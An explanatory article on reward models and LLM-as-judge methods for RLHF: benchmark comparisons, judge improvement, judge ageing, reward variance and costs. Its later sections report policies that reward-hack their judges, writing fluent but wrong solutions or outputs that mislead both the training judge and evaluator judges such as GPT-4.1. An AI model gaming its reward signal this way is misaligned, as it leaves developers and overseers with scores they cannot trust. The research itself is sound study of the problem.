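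The same 8-billion-parameter model came first in Malik and colleagues' RewardBench 2 ranking, with 84.1%. LMUnit, a 72-billion-parameter trained judge from Contextual AI, scored 82.1%. The best general models were Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro (79.5%) and Gemini 2.5 Flash (77.7%), followed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 (76.5%).

The exception is JudgeBench, where OpenAI's o3-mini, a general reasoning model, averaged 86.2% across the four subjects at its highest reasoning setting, compared with 80.0% for the main Skywork model and 83.4% for the experimental one. At its low setting, o3-mini scored 74.8%, below both Skywork models, so its lead depended on longer reasoning.

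### Improving a general judge without training

Developers can also make a general judge more accurate by changing how they use it. In *An Empirical Investigation of Practical LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques on RewardBench 2*, Lail (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.4 score each response separately from 1 to 10. The judge received credit only if the correct response scored higher than all the others. With one score per response, it was right 71.7% of the time.

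Adding a one-sentence instruction about what matters in each category raised accuracy to 74.7%. For mathematics, the instruction was to focus on valid reasoning, correct steps and an accurate final answer. Averaging eight scores per response had a larger effect, and combining the two methods gave the best result for GPT-5.4.

| Judge | Scores per response | Added criterion | Accuracy | Relative cost |
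|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1 | No | 71.7% | 1.0× |
| GPT-5.4 | 1 | Yes | 74.7% | 1.1× |
| GPT-5.4 | 8 | No | 81.5% | 5.0× |
| GPT-5.4 | 8 | Yes | 83.6% | 5.3× |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 8 | No | 79.2% | 1.2× |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 8 | Yes | 81.5% | 1.2× |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 1 | No | 52.3% | 0.1× |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 8 | No | 71.4% | 0.4× |

Eight scores cost only five times as much as one because the provider charges once for reading the prompt. Smaller models benefited most. With eight scores and a criterion, GPT-5.4 mini matched the larger model's eight-score result at about a quarter of the cost. Three scores gave most of the gain for every model.

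Much of the improvement probably comes from breaking ties. Ties counted as errors, and they fell from 353 of about 1,730 prompts with one score per response to 77 with eight. More elaborate methods, such as showing the judge a scored example or sending uncertain cases from the small model to the large one, didn't reliably improve on this.

The study's accuracy figures aren't directly comparable with the usual RewardBench 2 averages, because Lail left out the Ties category and weighted every prompt equally. Under the same calculation, the main Skywork model scores about 89%, still ahead of GPT-5.4's 83.6%. GPT-5.4 might have come closer with reasoning on, but the added criterion depends on knowing each prompt's category. The benchmark provides these labels, whereas a developer would have to categorize the training prompts first.

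Repeated sampling has helped some trained judges less. DeepSeek designed DeepSeek-GRM, a 27-billion-parameter judge from April 2025, for this method. The judge writes its own criteria for a prompt and grades the responses against them, and it can repeat this with different criteria each time. A second model, MetaRM, helps decide which attempts to count. In results that Liu and colleagues collected, adding MetaRM raised DeepSeek-GRM's accuracy from 88.5% to 90.4% on RewardBench and from 60.4% to 63.2% on a test of factual and logical correctness. On the correctness test, taking the majority of 32 verdicts raised the accuracy of another trained judge, the 70-billion-parameter J1, from 72.9% to only 73.7%.

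### Training both kinds on the same data

Skywork's lead may reflect its 26 million training pairs, which none of the judges learned from, rather than an inherent advantage of scalar models. *RLBFF*, by Wang, Zeng and colleagues at NVIDIA (2025), offers a fairer comparison between reward models that learned from the same prompts and responses. These came from HelpSteer3, the human feedback collection that NVIDIA also used for its Nemotron judges.

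One is an ordinary scalar model, and another is a judge that reasons about two responses and compares them. The other two learned from "principles", which are yes-or-no criteria such as whether a response is clear or accurate. HelpSteer3's labelers had written explanations of their opinions, and a language model extracted principles from them. The team kept only the approximately 33,000 principles that closely matched ones from every other labeler of the same response.

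Both principle-based models take a single response and a principle as input, then output "Yes" or "No". The reward is the log-odds of "Yes", much as in Mahan and colleagues' method.

One model answers immediately, so it is about as fast as an ordinary scalar reward model. The other writes out its reasoning before it answers. The results below are for RM-Bench, with model sizes in billions of parameters.

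| | Ordinary scalar (70B) | Pairwise reasoning judge (49B) | Principles, immediate answer (70B) | Principles, reasoning first (32B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 73.6% | 73.7% | 85.3% | 80.4% |
| Safety | 91.4% | 90.6% | 96.9% | 95.5% |
| Mathematics | 82.7% | 91.4% | 81.9% | 92.0% |
| Code | 66.1% | 75.0% | 70.4% | 77.0% |
| Hard style pairs | 64.2% | 71.2% | 80.5% | 83.4% |
| Overall | 78.5% | 82.7% | 83.6% | 86.2% |

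With either kind of training data, the reasoning model scored about nine or ten points higher than models without reasoning on mathematics, and seven to nine points higher on code. It had no such advantage on chat or safety. It also took more than ten seconds per comparison, while the models without reasoning took less than a tenth of a second.

In *RLBFF*, the 32-billion-parameter judge was built from Qwen and both models without reasoning were built from Llama, which could explain part of the difference in mathematics. Malik and colleagues found that scalar reward models built from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model beat some built from 70-billion-parameter Llama models on mathematics, probably because Qwen was already better at it. But Song and colleagues used the same base model for each type, and their comparison also favored reasoning judges.

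### Mathematics and code

General reasoning models do especially well when an answer is objectively right or wrong. In JudgeBench's coding category, o3-mini got every pair right at its highest reasoning setting, while the main Skywork model scored 78.6%. On logical reasoning, o3-mini scored 89.8% and Skywork 75.5%. Skywork was slightly ahead in mathematics, at 89.3% to 87.5%.

Reasoning seems to matter more than being trained as a judge. GPT-4o, a general model without extended reasoning, scored 59.5% on the coding pairs. The trained *RLBFF* judge that reasons scored 90.5%, compared with 81.0% for the version that answers immediately.

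Reasoning helps less when the judge needs to know a fact. On JudgeBench's knowledge questions, Skywork scored 76.6% and o3-mini scored 67.5%. The two *RLBFF* models with principles scored almost the same, 74.6% with reasoning and 74.0% without.

### Chat, safety and style

RewardBench 2 results show a different pattern outside mathematics. The GPT-5.4 scores below use both of Lail's improvements. Lail's study treats ties more strictly, which may put GPT-5.4 at a slight disadvantage.

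| Category | Skywork, scalar (8B) | LMUnit, trained judge (72B) | Gemini 2.5 Pro, general | GPT-5.4, general |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 84.6% | 87.2% | 75.5% | 89.1% |
| Precise instruction following | 66.3% | 54.4% | 61.9% | 48.8% |
| Mathematics | 77.6% | 72.7% | 89.8% | 79.2% |
| Safety | 96.7% | 91.3% | 88.1% | 93.2% |
| Focus | 98.4% | 96.8% | 80.5% | 82.8% |
| Ties | 81.2% | 90.1% | 81.1% | Not tested |

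Both general models lead on mathematics. On factuality, GPT-5.4 scores highest and Gemini 2.5 Pro lowest. The trained models' largest advantage is on Focus, where the wrong responses may be well written but don't quite answer the question. Both trained models score above 96% there, and both general models are at least 14 points behind. The differences on safety are smaller, but Skywork is still ahead.

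None of the models does well at judging whether a response follows precise instructions. This matters less in practice because a short program can check whether a response contains the letter "u" or has the right number of words.

The general models also struggle with chat in a test based on real people's preferences. Liu and colleagues report that GPT-4o agreed with those preferences 67.7% of the time and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 67.3%. Both beat every older scalar model in the comparison, none of which exceeded 64.2%, but the main Skywork model reached 77.3%. A scalar model's advantage in chat therefore depends on very good preference data.

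Reward models differ in how much style affects their accuracy. One older 70-billion-parameter scalar model fell from 92.1% on RM-Bench's easy pairs to 54.0% on the hard ones, which suggests that it relied heavily on appearance. Skywork fell only from 97.0% to 86.5%. Training on explicit principles can also make a reward model less sensitive to style. In *RLBFF*, such training raised accuracy on hard pairs by 16 points without written reasoning, and reasoning added only three more.

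General judges can handle style well if they reason. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 73.1% and 74.5% on RM-Bench overall, but in Xu and colleagues' experiments, DeepSeek's general reasoning model R1 scored 88.1%, compared with 68.0% for an 8-billion-parameter preference model. R1's score is close to the main Skywork model's 92.8%.

Reasoning judges are weaker when quality means something other than correctness. Wang and colleagues built PrincipleBench, a test of 487 response pairs in which one response is better in a specific way, such as being clearer or less repetitive. Their reasoning judge scored 83.8%, the best of the five judges tested, but every scalar model did better, scoring from 87.5% to 91.6%. The team suspects that judges built from reasoning models focus too much on correctness because their earlier training rewarded correct answers in mathematics and code.

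### Choosing among responses from one model

Most of these tests compare responses from different models. In reinforcement learning, the reward model has to compare rollouts from the same policy, which are often much more alike. JETTS, a benchmark by Zhou and colleagues, is closer to this because the judge picks the best of ten responses that one language model wrote to the same prompt.

One of the ten is the "greedy" response, which the model produces by always choosing the most probable next word. The benchmark measures how much the judge improves on it:

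helpfulness = (judge's result − greedy result) / (best possible result − greedy result)

Suppose a model's greedy response is correct on 60% of a set of problems, and at least one of the ten responses is correct on 80%. If the judge's choices are correct on 63%, its helpfulness is (63 − 60)/(80 − 60), or 0.15. A negative score means the developer would have done better to keep the greedy response.

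The team tested ten trained judges from 2024, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Skywork-Critic 70B had the highest average helpfulness, 0.177, followed by SFR-Judge 70B at 0.171. The best scalar reward model scored 0.113. All the judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters scored below 0.04, and several scored below zero. The 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Critic is only four points behind the 70-billion-parameter version on RewardBench, but its helpfulness was 0.039. A small judge's high RewardBench score can be misleading.

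The judges helped most on instruction-following tasks and usually helped somewhat with mathematics, but they tended to make code worse. Even in mathematics, none reliably beat choosing the most common final answer. These judges are older than the reasoning models that do so well on JudgeBench's coding questions, so the code results may be out of date.

The best results also came from comparing every pair of responses, which takes 45 comparisons for ten responses. When the judges rated responses one at a time, they scored them too high and often gave several of them the top score. Lail's results suggest that averaging repeated scores could reduce this problem.

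### How trained judges age

A judge learns from the responses available when it is trained, but the policies it assesses keep improving. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of this change using answers to difficult mathematics problems from two groups of language models. The older models solved 17–26% of the problems, and the newer ones 42–50%. Each test pair contained a right and a wrong answer from the same model.

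The team trained judges from three base models, using three training methods for each. All nine judges trained on the weaker models' answers were less accurate on the stronger models' answers, by 0.9 to 6.2 points. Retraining on the stronger models' answers improved accuracy on those answers in all nine cases, by up to 7.6 points, so harder-to-spot mistakes could explain at most part of the drop. The retrained judges remained fairly accurate on the weaker models' answers, with changes ranging from a loss of 3.3 points to a gain of 2.1.

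Judges were also less accurate on unfamiliar questions than on new answers to questions from their training data in 17 of 18 comparisons, by up to 10.2 points. A policy's training prompts may differ from the judge's, so accuracy on familiar questions can overstate how well the judge will work on them.

Developers who use a trained judge may therefore need to repeat reward fitting as their policies improve. Continuing to train an existing judge on newer answers recovered much of the lost accuracy, so they don't always have to start from scratch. The study didn't include scalar reward models, but these also learn from stored responses and could lose accuracy in the same way. With a general judge, developers can switch to a newer model without collecting more preference pairs.

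## Does a more accurate judge produce a better-trained model?

A more accurate judge produces a better-trained model only up to a point. A policy trained against a very inaccurate judge learns the wrong things, but among judges that do well on accuracy tests, the most accurate one often doesn't produce the best policy. Accuracy tests use stored responses, but during training the policy writes new ones and drifts toward whatever the judge overrates. A judge can also rank responses correctly but score them so similarly that the policy learns slowly.

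### Training judges to imitate a stronger one

Having people rate every policy at every stage of training would be very expensive. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues at Meta and Yale (2026) used a language model instead of human raters. Their reference judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, and its scores defined quality throughout the experiment. They trained smaller judges to imitate the reference judge, trained policies against the smaller judges, and then had that reference judge score the policies.

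The reference judge first scored responses to a wide range of prompts from 0 to 9, which gave about 164,000 training examples. The smaller judges started as Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. Non-reasoning judges learned to output the score immediately. Reasoning judges learned to imitate the reference judge's written reasoning as well as its score, then practiced with GRPO. The reward for practice was:

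reward = 1 − (error)² / 81

A judge that gave a 5 when the reference judge gave an 8 received a reward of 1 − 9/81, or about 0.89. This training mainly taught the judges to finish their verdicts in the right format, and the share of unreadable outputs fell from 5–10% to less than 1%.

The team measured agreement with the reference judge on a scale where 100 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Untuned Qwen3 judges with 4 to 14 billion parameters scored about 42 to 54. After training, they scored about 83 to 89, and the reasoning judges scored barely higher than the others. A developer choosing a judge from these results would have had little reason to prefer one that reasons.

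### What happened in policy training

Liu and colleagues then trained three policies with GRPO, starting from Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3 4B. At regular intervals, the judge used in training and the reference judge both scored each policy's responses to 1,000 new prompts.

The judges used in training scored nearly every policy close to a perfect 9 by the end. But the reference judge's scores for every policy trained against a non-reasoning judge rose at first and then fell sharply, the usual pattern of reward hacking. Larger judges delayed the decline and allowed a higher peak, but even the 14-billion-parameter judge didn't prevent it. A KL penalty didn't prevent it either, at any of the four strengths the team tried.

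Policies trained against the 4- and 8-billion-parameter reasoning judges kept getting higher scores from the reference judge, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then rapidly. The table lists each judge's agreement alongside the result of training against it.

| Judge used in training | Agreement with reference judge | Reference judge's scores for the final policies |
|---|---|---|
| Non-reasoning, 14B | 87.8 | Low |
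| Non-reasoning with rubrics, 14B | 89.7 | Low |
| Reasoning, reinforcement learning only, 4B | 85.1 | Low |
| Reasoning, reinforcement learning only, 8B | 86.0 | Low |
| Reasoning, imitation first, 4B | 85.9 | High |
| Reasoning, imitation first, 8B | 89.3 | High |

A judge's agreement doesn't predict how good the trained model will be. The judge with the highest agreement, 89.7, used rubrics that the reference judge wrote for each prompt, but training with it led to reward hacking. Training with a judge whose agreement was only 85.9 produced policies that the reference judge scored highly.

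The judges trained only with reinforcement learning also reasoned before scoring, but they had never seen the reference judge's reasoning, and policies hacked them too. Reasoning alone therefore doesn't explain the difference either. Judges that imitated shorter reasoning from the reference judge produced weaker policies on average, and the shortest reasoning led to the most hacking. The smallest reasoning judge, with 1.7 billion parameters, made the hacking less severe but didn't prevent it.

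The team also used Qwen3 4B as a reasoning judge without fine-tuning it, which is the closest this experiment comes to skipping reward fitting. The scores it gave rose quickly, but the reference judge's scores improved little.

### Why the high scores are misleading

Liu and colleagues read the responses and found that the policies trained against reasoning judges got their high scores by producing outputs that misled both the reference judge and GPT-4.1, the judge for the chat benchmark Arena-Hard. Rewriting the reference judge's instructions to guard against this didn't help.

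The result therefore doesn't show that reasoning judges work. The reference judge's scores were supposed to measure real quality, but they stopped doing so once a policy had learned to mislead it. Policies hacked both kinds of judge, but the reference judge's scores exposed this only for non-reasoning judges, because the reference judge shared the weaknesses that policies exploited in reasoning judges. The reasoning judges may have picked up those weaknesses, along with the reference judge's strengths, by imitating its reasoning. That would explain why judges trained without that reasoning didn't have the same effect. Some of the slow early improvement could be genuine, but the experiment has no independent measure of quality to confirm it.

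The Arena-Hard results are a problem for evaluation generally. On its creative-writing prompts, the 8-billion-parameter Llama policy scored 89.6%, ahead of Google's Gemini 2.5 at 85.2% and close to OpenAI's o3 at 92.4%. Another version, trained against a pairwise reasoning judge, scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on difficult general prompts, where o3 scored 86.8%. Arena-Hard uses a different judge and different prompts from training, and it compares responses instead of scoring them one at a time, but none of these differences exposed the problem. A high score from a second language-model judge is therefore weak evidence that a policy trained against another has improved.

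### Training results on problems with known answers

Mathematics offers a better check, because a program can compare a policy's final answer with the correct one. In *RLLM*, Whitehouse, Saha and colleagues at Meta trained a Qwen3 policy with 1.7 billion parameters on 3,000 difficult problems. The reward models scored its solutions without seeing the correct answers. The researchers then tested the policy on five mathematics competitions.

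| Source of the reward | Type | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | – | 35.2% |
| Athene-RM 8B | Scalar | 29.8% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 8B | Scalar | 36.0% |
| AceMath 7B | Scalar, for mathematics | 36.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | General judge | 35.7% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | General judge | 38.8% |
| gpt-oss-120b | General judge | 41.3% |
| Qwen3 32B | General judge | 41.9% |
| Qwen3 32B, trained to judge | Trained judge | 43.4% |

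This is good evidence that a judge can improve a policy, even when the judge is a general model with no reward fitting. Qwen3 32B raised the policy's accuracy by 6.7 points with only a prompt, and training it to judge added another 1.5 points. Skywork-Reward-V2, the scalar model that leads RewardBench 2, raised accuracy by less than a point.

The comparison isn't entirely fair to scalar models, because the best judges were at least four times larger. At 8 billion parameters, the general Llama judge did no better than Skywork. But size can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen3 1.7B improved the policy more than any scalar model did. In that case, the policy and the judge started as the same model. Qwen3 can reason at length before giving a score, which probably gives it an advantage in mathematics.

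The same paper reports gains on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, but language models grade both tests, so those gains are less convincing.

Judges that don't reason can fail badly even on simple problems. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) used general judges to train policies on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. Each judge saw a problem and a solution, but not the correct answer, and had to say immediately whether the solution was right. The reward came from the probability the judge gave to "Yes". The table shows results for a policy with 1.5 billion parameters over 150 training steps.

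| Source of the reward | Solutions the judge accepted | Solutions that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B judge | 78% → 99% | 61% → 43% |
| Qwen2.5 3B judge | 69% → 90% | 61% → 59% |
| Qwen2.5 7B judge | 66% → 78% | 61% → 61% |
| Correct answers | – | 61% → 65% |

With all three judges, acceptance rose but accuracy didn't. The last row shows that the policy could improve with the same training method when the reward was reliable. On a larger set of 500 problems, training on correct answers raised the policy's accuracy by 5.4 points. A smaller policy made no clear progress even with correct answers, so Wang doesn't blame the judges for its failure to improve.

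Across 12 combinations of judge and policy, judges that were better at separating right from wrong solutions before training tended to accept fewer new mistakes later. But even the 7-billion-parameter judge went from accepting 22% of the policy's wrong solutions at first to accepting 54% later in training. Most of the wrong solutions it accepted were fluent but contained an error, such as a wrong final sum.

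*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) found the same pattern when a Qwen3 model learned from its own verdicts with its reasoning suppressed. The model went from accepting 72% of its answers to accepting 94%, but the share that were correct stayed at 20%. A strict panel of judges from three model families still accepted 55% of the wrong answers the model had learned to write, and training against the panel didn't solve the problem.

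In *RLLM*, a Qwen3 model also judged its own answers but improved by 3.6 points. The most obvious difference is the judge's reasoning, but the training problems and methods also differed.

### Equally accurate judges with different results

Two judges can reach the same verdicts for different reasons. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared Qwen3 14B, a general judge, with RRM-32B, a judge trained on preference data. Their accuracy differed by less than one percentage point on each of three tests, including RewardBench 2. Each judge was then used to train the same 8-billion-parameter policy. Rewards rose steadily in both runs, but the performance of the policy trained with RRM-32B collapsed, while the one trained with Qwen3 14B kept improving across general tasks, science, code and instruction following.

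To find out why, the team checked whether each judge had good reasons for its correct verdicts. Suppose a user describes a presentation that went badly, and one reply is sympathetic while the other is cold. A judge might choose the sympathetic reply because it has bullet points. This is a success on the accuracy test, but a policy trained against the judge learns to write bullet points.

On HelpSteer3, 59% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts had unsound reasons, compared with 40% for Qwen3 14B. The gap was similar or larger on the other two tests. Ordinary judge training, which rewards only correct verdicts, can make the problem worse. It raised Qwen3 14B's accuracy from 74.1% to 75.5%, but also raised the share of unsound reasons from 40% to 46.9%. Rewarding a verdict only when its reasons were also sound reduced that share to 29.2%, and judges trained this way produced better policies. The main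 weakness of this evidence is that one model, Gemini 3 Pro, both supplied the reference reasons and decided whether the judges' reasons matched them.

A newer experiment complicates the case for judges that reason. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained policies to write stories. Their reference judge was a 32-billion-parameter model trained on Reddit votes, which gave its verdicts without reasoning. They trained smaller judges on those verdicts, then trained policies with online DPO. This method isn't offline preference tuning, because it applies the DPO update to fresh pairs of rollouts that a judge has just compared.

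Reasoning judges were more accurate at every size, but non-reasoning judges produced the better policy in seven of eight comparisons, five of them by a statistically clear margin. Accuracy was also a poor guide to when to stop training a judge. One reasoning judge produced a better policy at 79.2% accuracy than it did after further training raised its accuracy to 82.3%.

This seems to contradict Liu and colleagues, but in both experiments the policies that scored best had trained against judges that worked in the same way as the reference judge. Liu's reference judge reasoned, and the successful judges had copied its reasoning. Raychev's reference judge answered immediately, as did the judges that did best. Raychev's reasoning judges had learned through reinforcement learning alone, like the ones that failed in Liu's experiment. The best policies may have scored well because their judges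 shared the reference judge's preferences, a possibility that Raychev and colleagues raise but didn't test.

They used a different, larger Qwen3 model to compare some of the best stories from each method. It chose the stories from policies trained against non-reasoning judges in 42 of 80 cases, too close to an even split to settle the question. In one of these groups, 94% of the stories began with the same line, so a high score didn't guarantee varied writing.

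A larger judge helps more consistently than a reasoning judge. Raychev's best judge for training a 4-billion-parameter policy was the largest non-reasoning one, with 14 billion parameters. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports that a 7-billion-parameter reward model tended to make a policy's responses longer, while a 72-billion-parameter one kept their length much more stable. Training with the larger model also produced the best Arena-Hard scores and about 3% higher accuracy on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition with known answers. These results fit NVIDIA's decision to build a larger judge for Nemotron 3 Ultra.

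### Why an accurate reward model can train a policy slowly

Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, but a policy also learns from the gaps between them. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, express this with reward variance, which measures how widely a reward model's scores are spread across the responses a policy is likely to write:

reward variance = average of (score − average score)²

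Suppose a policy is equally likely to write any of four responses, and two reward models score them.

| | True quality | Reward model A | Reward model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response 1 | 0.9 | 0.52 | 0.6 |
| Response 2 | 0.6 | 0.51 | 0.9 |
| Response 3 | 0.4 | 0.49 | 0.1 |
| Response 4 | 0.1 | 0.48 | 0.4 |

Model A ranks all six pairs correctly (100% accuracy), but its reward variance is only 0.00025. Model B gets two pairs wrong (67% accuracy), but its variance is 0.085.

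A basic reinforcement learning algorithm pushes each response up or down in proportion to how far its score is from the average. Model A pushes response 1 up by only 0.02 and response 4 down by the same amount. Model B makes much larger changes, and most of them favor the two better responses. The estimated effect on true quality is the sum of each response's push times the gap between its true quality and the average. This sum is 0.018 for model A and 0.16 for model B, so model B, the less accurate one, improves the policy about nine times as fast at the start.

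Razin and colleagues prove that low variance slows training however accurate the reward model is. The minimum time needed for a given improvement grows in proportion to:

1 / (reward variance)^(1/3)

If the variance is 1,000 times smaller, this minimum is ten times longer. The proof assumes very small training steps and exactly calculated updates, which real training only approximates.

The team tested the idea by training a 2.8-billion-parameter policy, using an existing reward model's scores as a proxy for true quality. They made a perfectly accurate reward model with a variance of 0.111 by keeping the order of the true scores but shrinking the gaps between them. Another reward model was only 66% accurate on the policy's responses but had a variance of 0.630. True quality rose significantly more slowly with the perfectly accurate model than with the less accurate ones. Across all the reward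 sources, variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the improvement in true quality after one pass through the training prompts. Combining variance with accuracy raised the correlation to 0.94.

Accuracy matters more in longer training. With the less accurate reward models, true quality stopped rising sooner and could fall because of reward hacking. High reward variance speeds up learning, even when the rewards favor the wrong behavior.

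GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, so models A and B would have equally large effects, and A would do better in this example because its ranking is perfect. But the division also magnifies any random variation in the scores. If a judge gives nearly the same score to every rollout, much of the remaining variation may be noise. This is another reason to use expected scores or average several scores when a judge gives whole numbers.

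Some scoring errors also matter more than others. A follow-up paper, *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026), shows that a wrong score does little harm if the policy almost never writes the response. A wrong score can even help. If a policy often writes a mediocre response and rarely writes an excellent one, an accurate reward can keep it stuck on the mediocre one for a long time. Scoring the mediocre response too low pushes the policy away from it. The team developed versions of the accuracy test that give more weight to harmful errors. These usually predicted training results better than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlation was still sometimes weak.

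### Testing a judge on the policy's own responses

The same reward model can have high variance for one policy and low variance for another, because the policies write different responses. When Razin and colleagues trained several policies against four public reward models, the best reward model varied from policy to policy. One reward model had the highest variance for every policy but was too inaccurate to produce the largest real improvement.

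A judge's accuracy is more informative when the test uses responses from the policy the judge will train. Whitehouse and colleagues measured how often their judges could tell the 1.7-billion-parameter policy's correct solutions from its incorrect ones.

| Judge | Accuracy on the policy's solutions | Policy's competition accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B, general | 56.6% | 38.8% |
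| Qwen3 1.7B, trained | 56.9% | 37.8% |
| Qwen3 32B, general | 70.3% | 41.9% |
| Qwen3 32B, trained | 81.1% | 43.4% |

Here, clear differences in accuracy did correspond to differences in the trained policies. Training the small judge barely changed its accuracy and didn't improve the policy.

The team also trained two versions of the 32-billion-parameter judge, one on solutions from a model weaker than the policy and the other on solutions from a stronger model. Both became more accurate on the kind of solutions they were trained on, but neither produced a better policy.

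Malik and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about reward models in general. They write that high benchmark accuracy is necessary but not sufficient for good reinforcement learning, and that it is a better guide to how well a reward model picks the best of several finished responses than to how well it works in PPO training. They advise developers to use a high-scoring reward model's training recipe in their own pipeline instead of just downloading the model.

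A judge may still need reward fitting to produce the best results, but it may not need human preference data. Whitehouse's best judge learned from 18,774 of the policy's own solutions, which gpt-oss-120b had labeled right or wrong.

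## What does a reward model cost to train and to run?

Training a reward model usually takes only a small share of the compute in RLHF. Human preference labels can cost far more than the training, and so can scoring the rollouts, which is repeated in every run. A general language-model judge needs no preference labels or training, but each score costs more. Whether it saves money depends mostly on the price of the labels and on how many policies developers would have trained with the reward model.

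Labels and reward-model training are fixed costs, which developers can spread over many runs. Each new policy also brings running costs, because developers have to compute the scores, keep the scorer in memory and wait for it to return them. The claim that reward-model training is the cost bottleneck of RLHF mixes these two kinds of cost.

### What a preference label costs

*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) estimates the cost of choosing the better of two Reddit summaries. Google Cloud's annotation service charged about $0.11 per 50 words, and a labeler had to read 304 words, so a human label cost about $0.67. The GPT-4 prompt was 830 tokens (words or parts of words) long, and the output was 61. At 2023 prices that came to about $0.03, or $0.06 when GPT-4 judged each pair in both orders. The estimate leaves out the cost of training labelers and setting up the AI labeling.

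Later prices vary widely with the task. For *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), people sorted TikTok comments, which takes far less reading than comparing two chatbot responses. In *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026), three crowdworkers labeled each example. *Balancing the Budget* (2025) gives general estimates for training data.

| Task | Human label | AI label |
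|---|---|---|
| Comparing two summaries | $0.67 | $0.06 |
| Training examples in general | $0.50–1.00 | $0.001–0.01 |
| Detecting hate speech in a comment | $0.083 | $0.001 |
| Labeling sentiment | About $0.55 for three people | $0.0025 or less (self-hosted model), $0.36 (GPT-5.2 Pro) |

AI labels are usually much cheaper than human labels, but the most expensive models cost nearly as much as crowdworkers. The nominal price of human labels can also be too low, because some of the work is unusable. Crowdworkers for *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), a study of how people interpret the word "they", nominally cost $0.41 per example. The researchers had to pay every worker but kept only some workers' answers, which raised the price of a usable example to $0.93.

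Chatbot developers often buy preference data from specialist vendors. Lambert describes a contract of about $500,000 as small. The vendor delivers the data in weekly batches over six weeks, and developers often discard much of the early data. The responses being compared should also come from the policy in training or a closely related model, so developers may need new comparisons as the policy improves. Meta collected preference data for Llama 2 in 14 stages.

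These prices are a reason to look for cheaper labels, but not necessarily to give up the reward model, because an AI model can label the preference pairs used to train it, with some loss of accuracy. Liu and colleagues at Skywork AI relabeled their human-verified preference pairs in several ways and measured agreement with the original labels.

| Who labeled the pairs | Objective questions | Subjective questions |
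|---|---|---|
| Language models alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without AI tools | 81% | 76% |
| Language models guided by similar human-labeled examples | 93% | 84% |

Language models alone were six points behind people on objective questions and 13 points behind on subjective ones. Lambert notes that AI preference labels perform about as well as human ones in academic work, but that leading companies treat their human preference data as a competitive advantage.

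### Counting the operations

Two rules of thumb give the approximate number of arithmetic operations:

training ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

scoring ≈ 2 × parameters × tokens read or written

When a model processes a token, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition. Training also requires about four more operations per parameter to calculate how each parameter should change. *When To Solve, When To Verify* (Singhi, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) also counts two operations per parameter for each token a judge writes.

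Suppose a developer fits a scalar reward model with 8 billion parameters on 100,000 preference pairs. Each prompt and response together have 1,000 tokens, and each pair has two responses, so the model reads 200 million tokens:

training = 6 × 8 billion × 200 million ≈ 1 × 10^19 operations

The policy then trains for 1,200 steps with 1,024 rollouts each, or 1.23 million rollouts in total:

scoring = 2 × 8 billion × 1.23 million × 1,000 ≈ 2 × 10^19 operations

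Scoring the rollouts in a single policy run thus takes twice as many operations as training the reward model. A general judge doesn't need this training, but if it writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning about each rollout, it processes twice as many tokens as the scalar reward model. The table also includes a larger general judge that uses 37 billion parameters for each token, as DeepSeek-R1 does. All figures are in units of 10^19 operations.

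| Source of the reward | Reward fitting | Scoring one run | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar reward model, 8B | 0.96 | 1.97 | 2.9 |
| General judge, 8B | 0 | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| General judge, 37B active | 0 | 18.2 | 18.2 |

The larger judge uses about six times as many operations as the scalar model, even though nobody trained it to judge.

If the policy also has 8 billion parameters, generating the rollouts takes about 2 × 10^19 operations and training on them takes another 6 × 10^19. Training the reward model then accounts for about 9% of the scalar pipeline's compute. The share is smaller when the policy is much larger than the reward model, as it was for InstructGPT. *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* (2025) likewise describes reward models as taking less compute to train than a policy with PPO or DPO, even when both models are the same size.

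With an exceptionally large dataset, training the reward model can take more compute than training the policy. Skywork trained its best-known reward models on 26 million pairs. At 1,000 tokens per response, training an 8-billion-parameter model on that many pairs would take 2.5 × 10^21 operations, over 30 times as many as the policy run in the example. That much training wouldn't make sense for a single project, but Skywork published the models, so thousands of projects can use them.

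Training a reward model with LoRA adapters leaves the original weights frozen. Because training doesn't have to compute updates for those weights, it takes about four operations per parameter instead of six and uses much less memory. Agnihotri and Pandey use an adapter for their judge, but the savings also apply to ordinary reward models, which *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) had already trained with LoRA. Its method merges the adapter into the original weights after training, so scoring takes no more compute than it would without an adapter.

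The labels cost much more than any of this training. In *Balancing the Budget*, training an 8-billion-parameter model with LoRA on 10,000 short math examples took about an hour on a GPU that rented for $1.75 an hour. At the paper's estimated prices for human labeling, the same number of labeled examples would cost $5,000 to $10,000.

### Why writing is slower than reading

Operation counts understate the cost of running a judge. A scalar reward model processes a whole response at once, so the GPU can load each weight from memory once and use it for a thousand tokens. A judge writes its reasoning one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it, so the GPU has to load all the weights again for every token.

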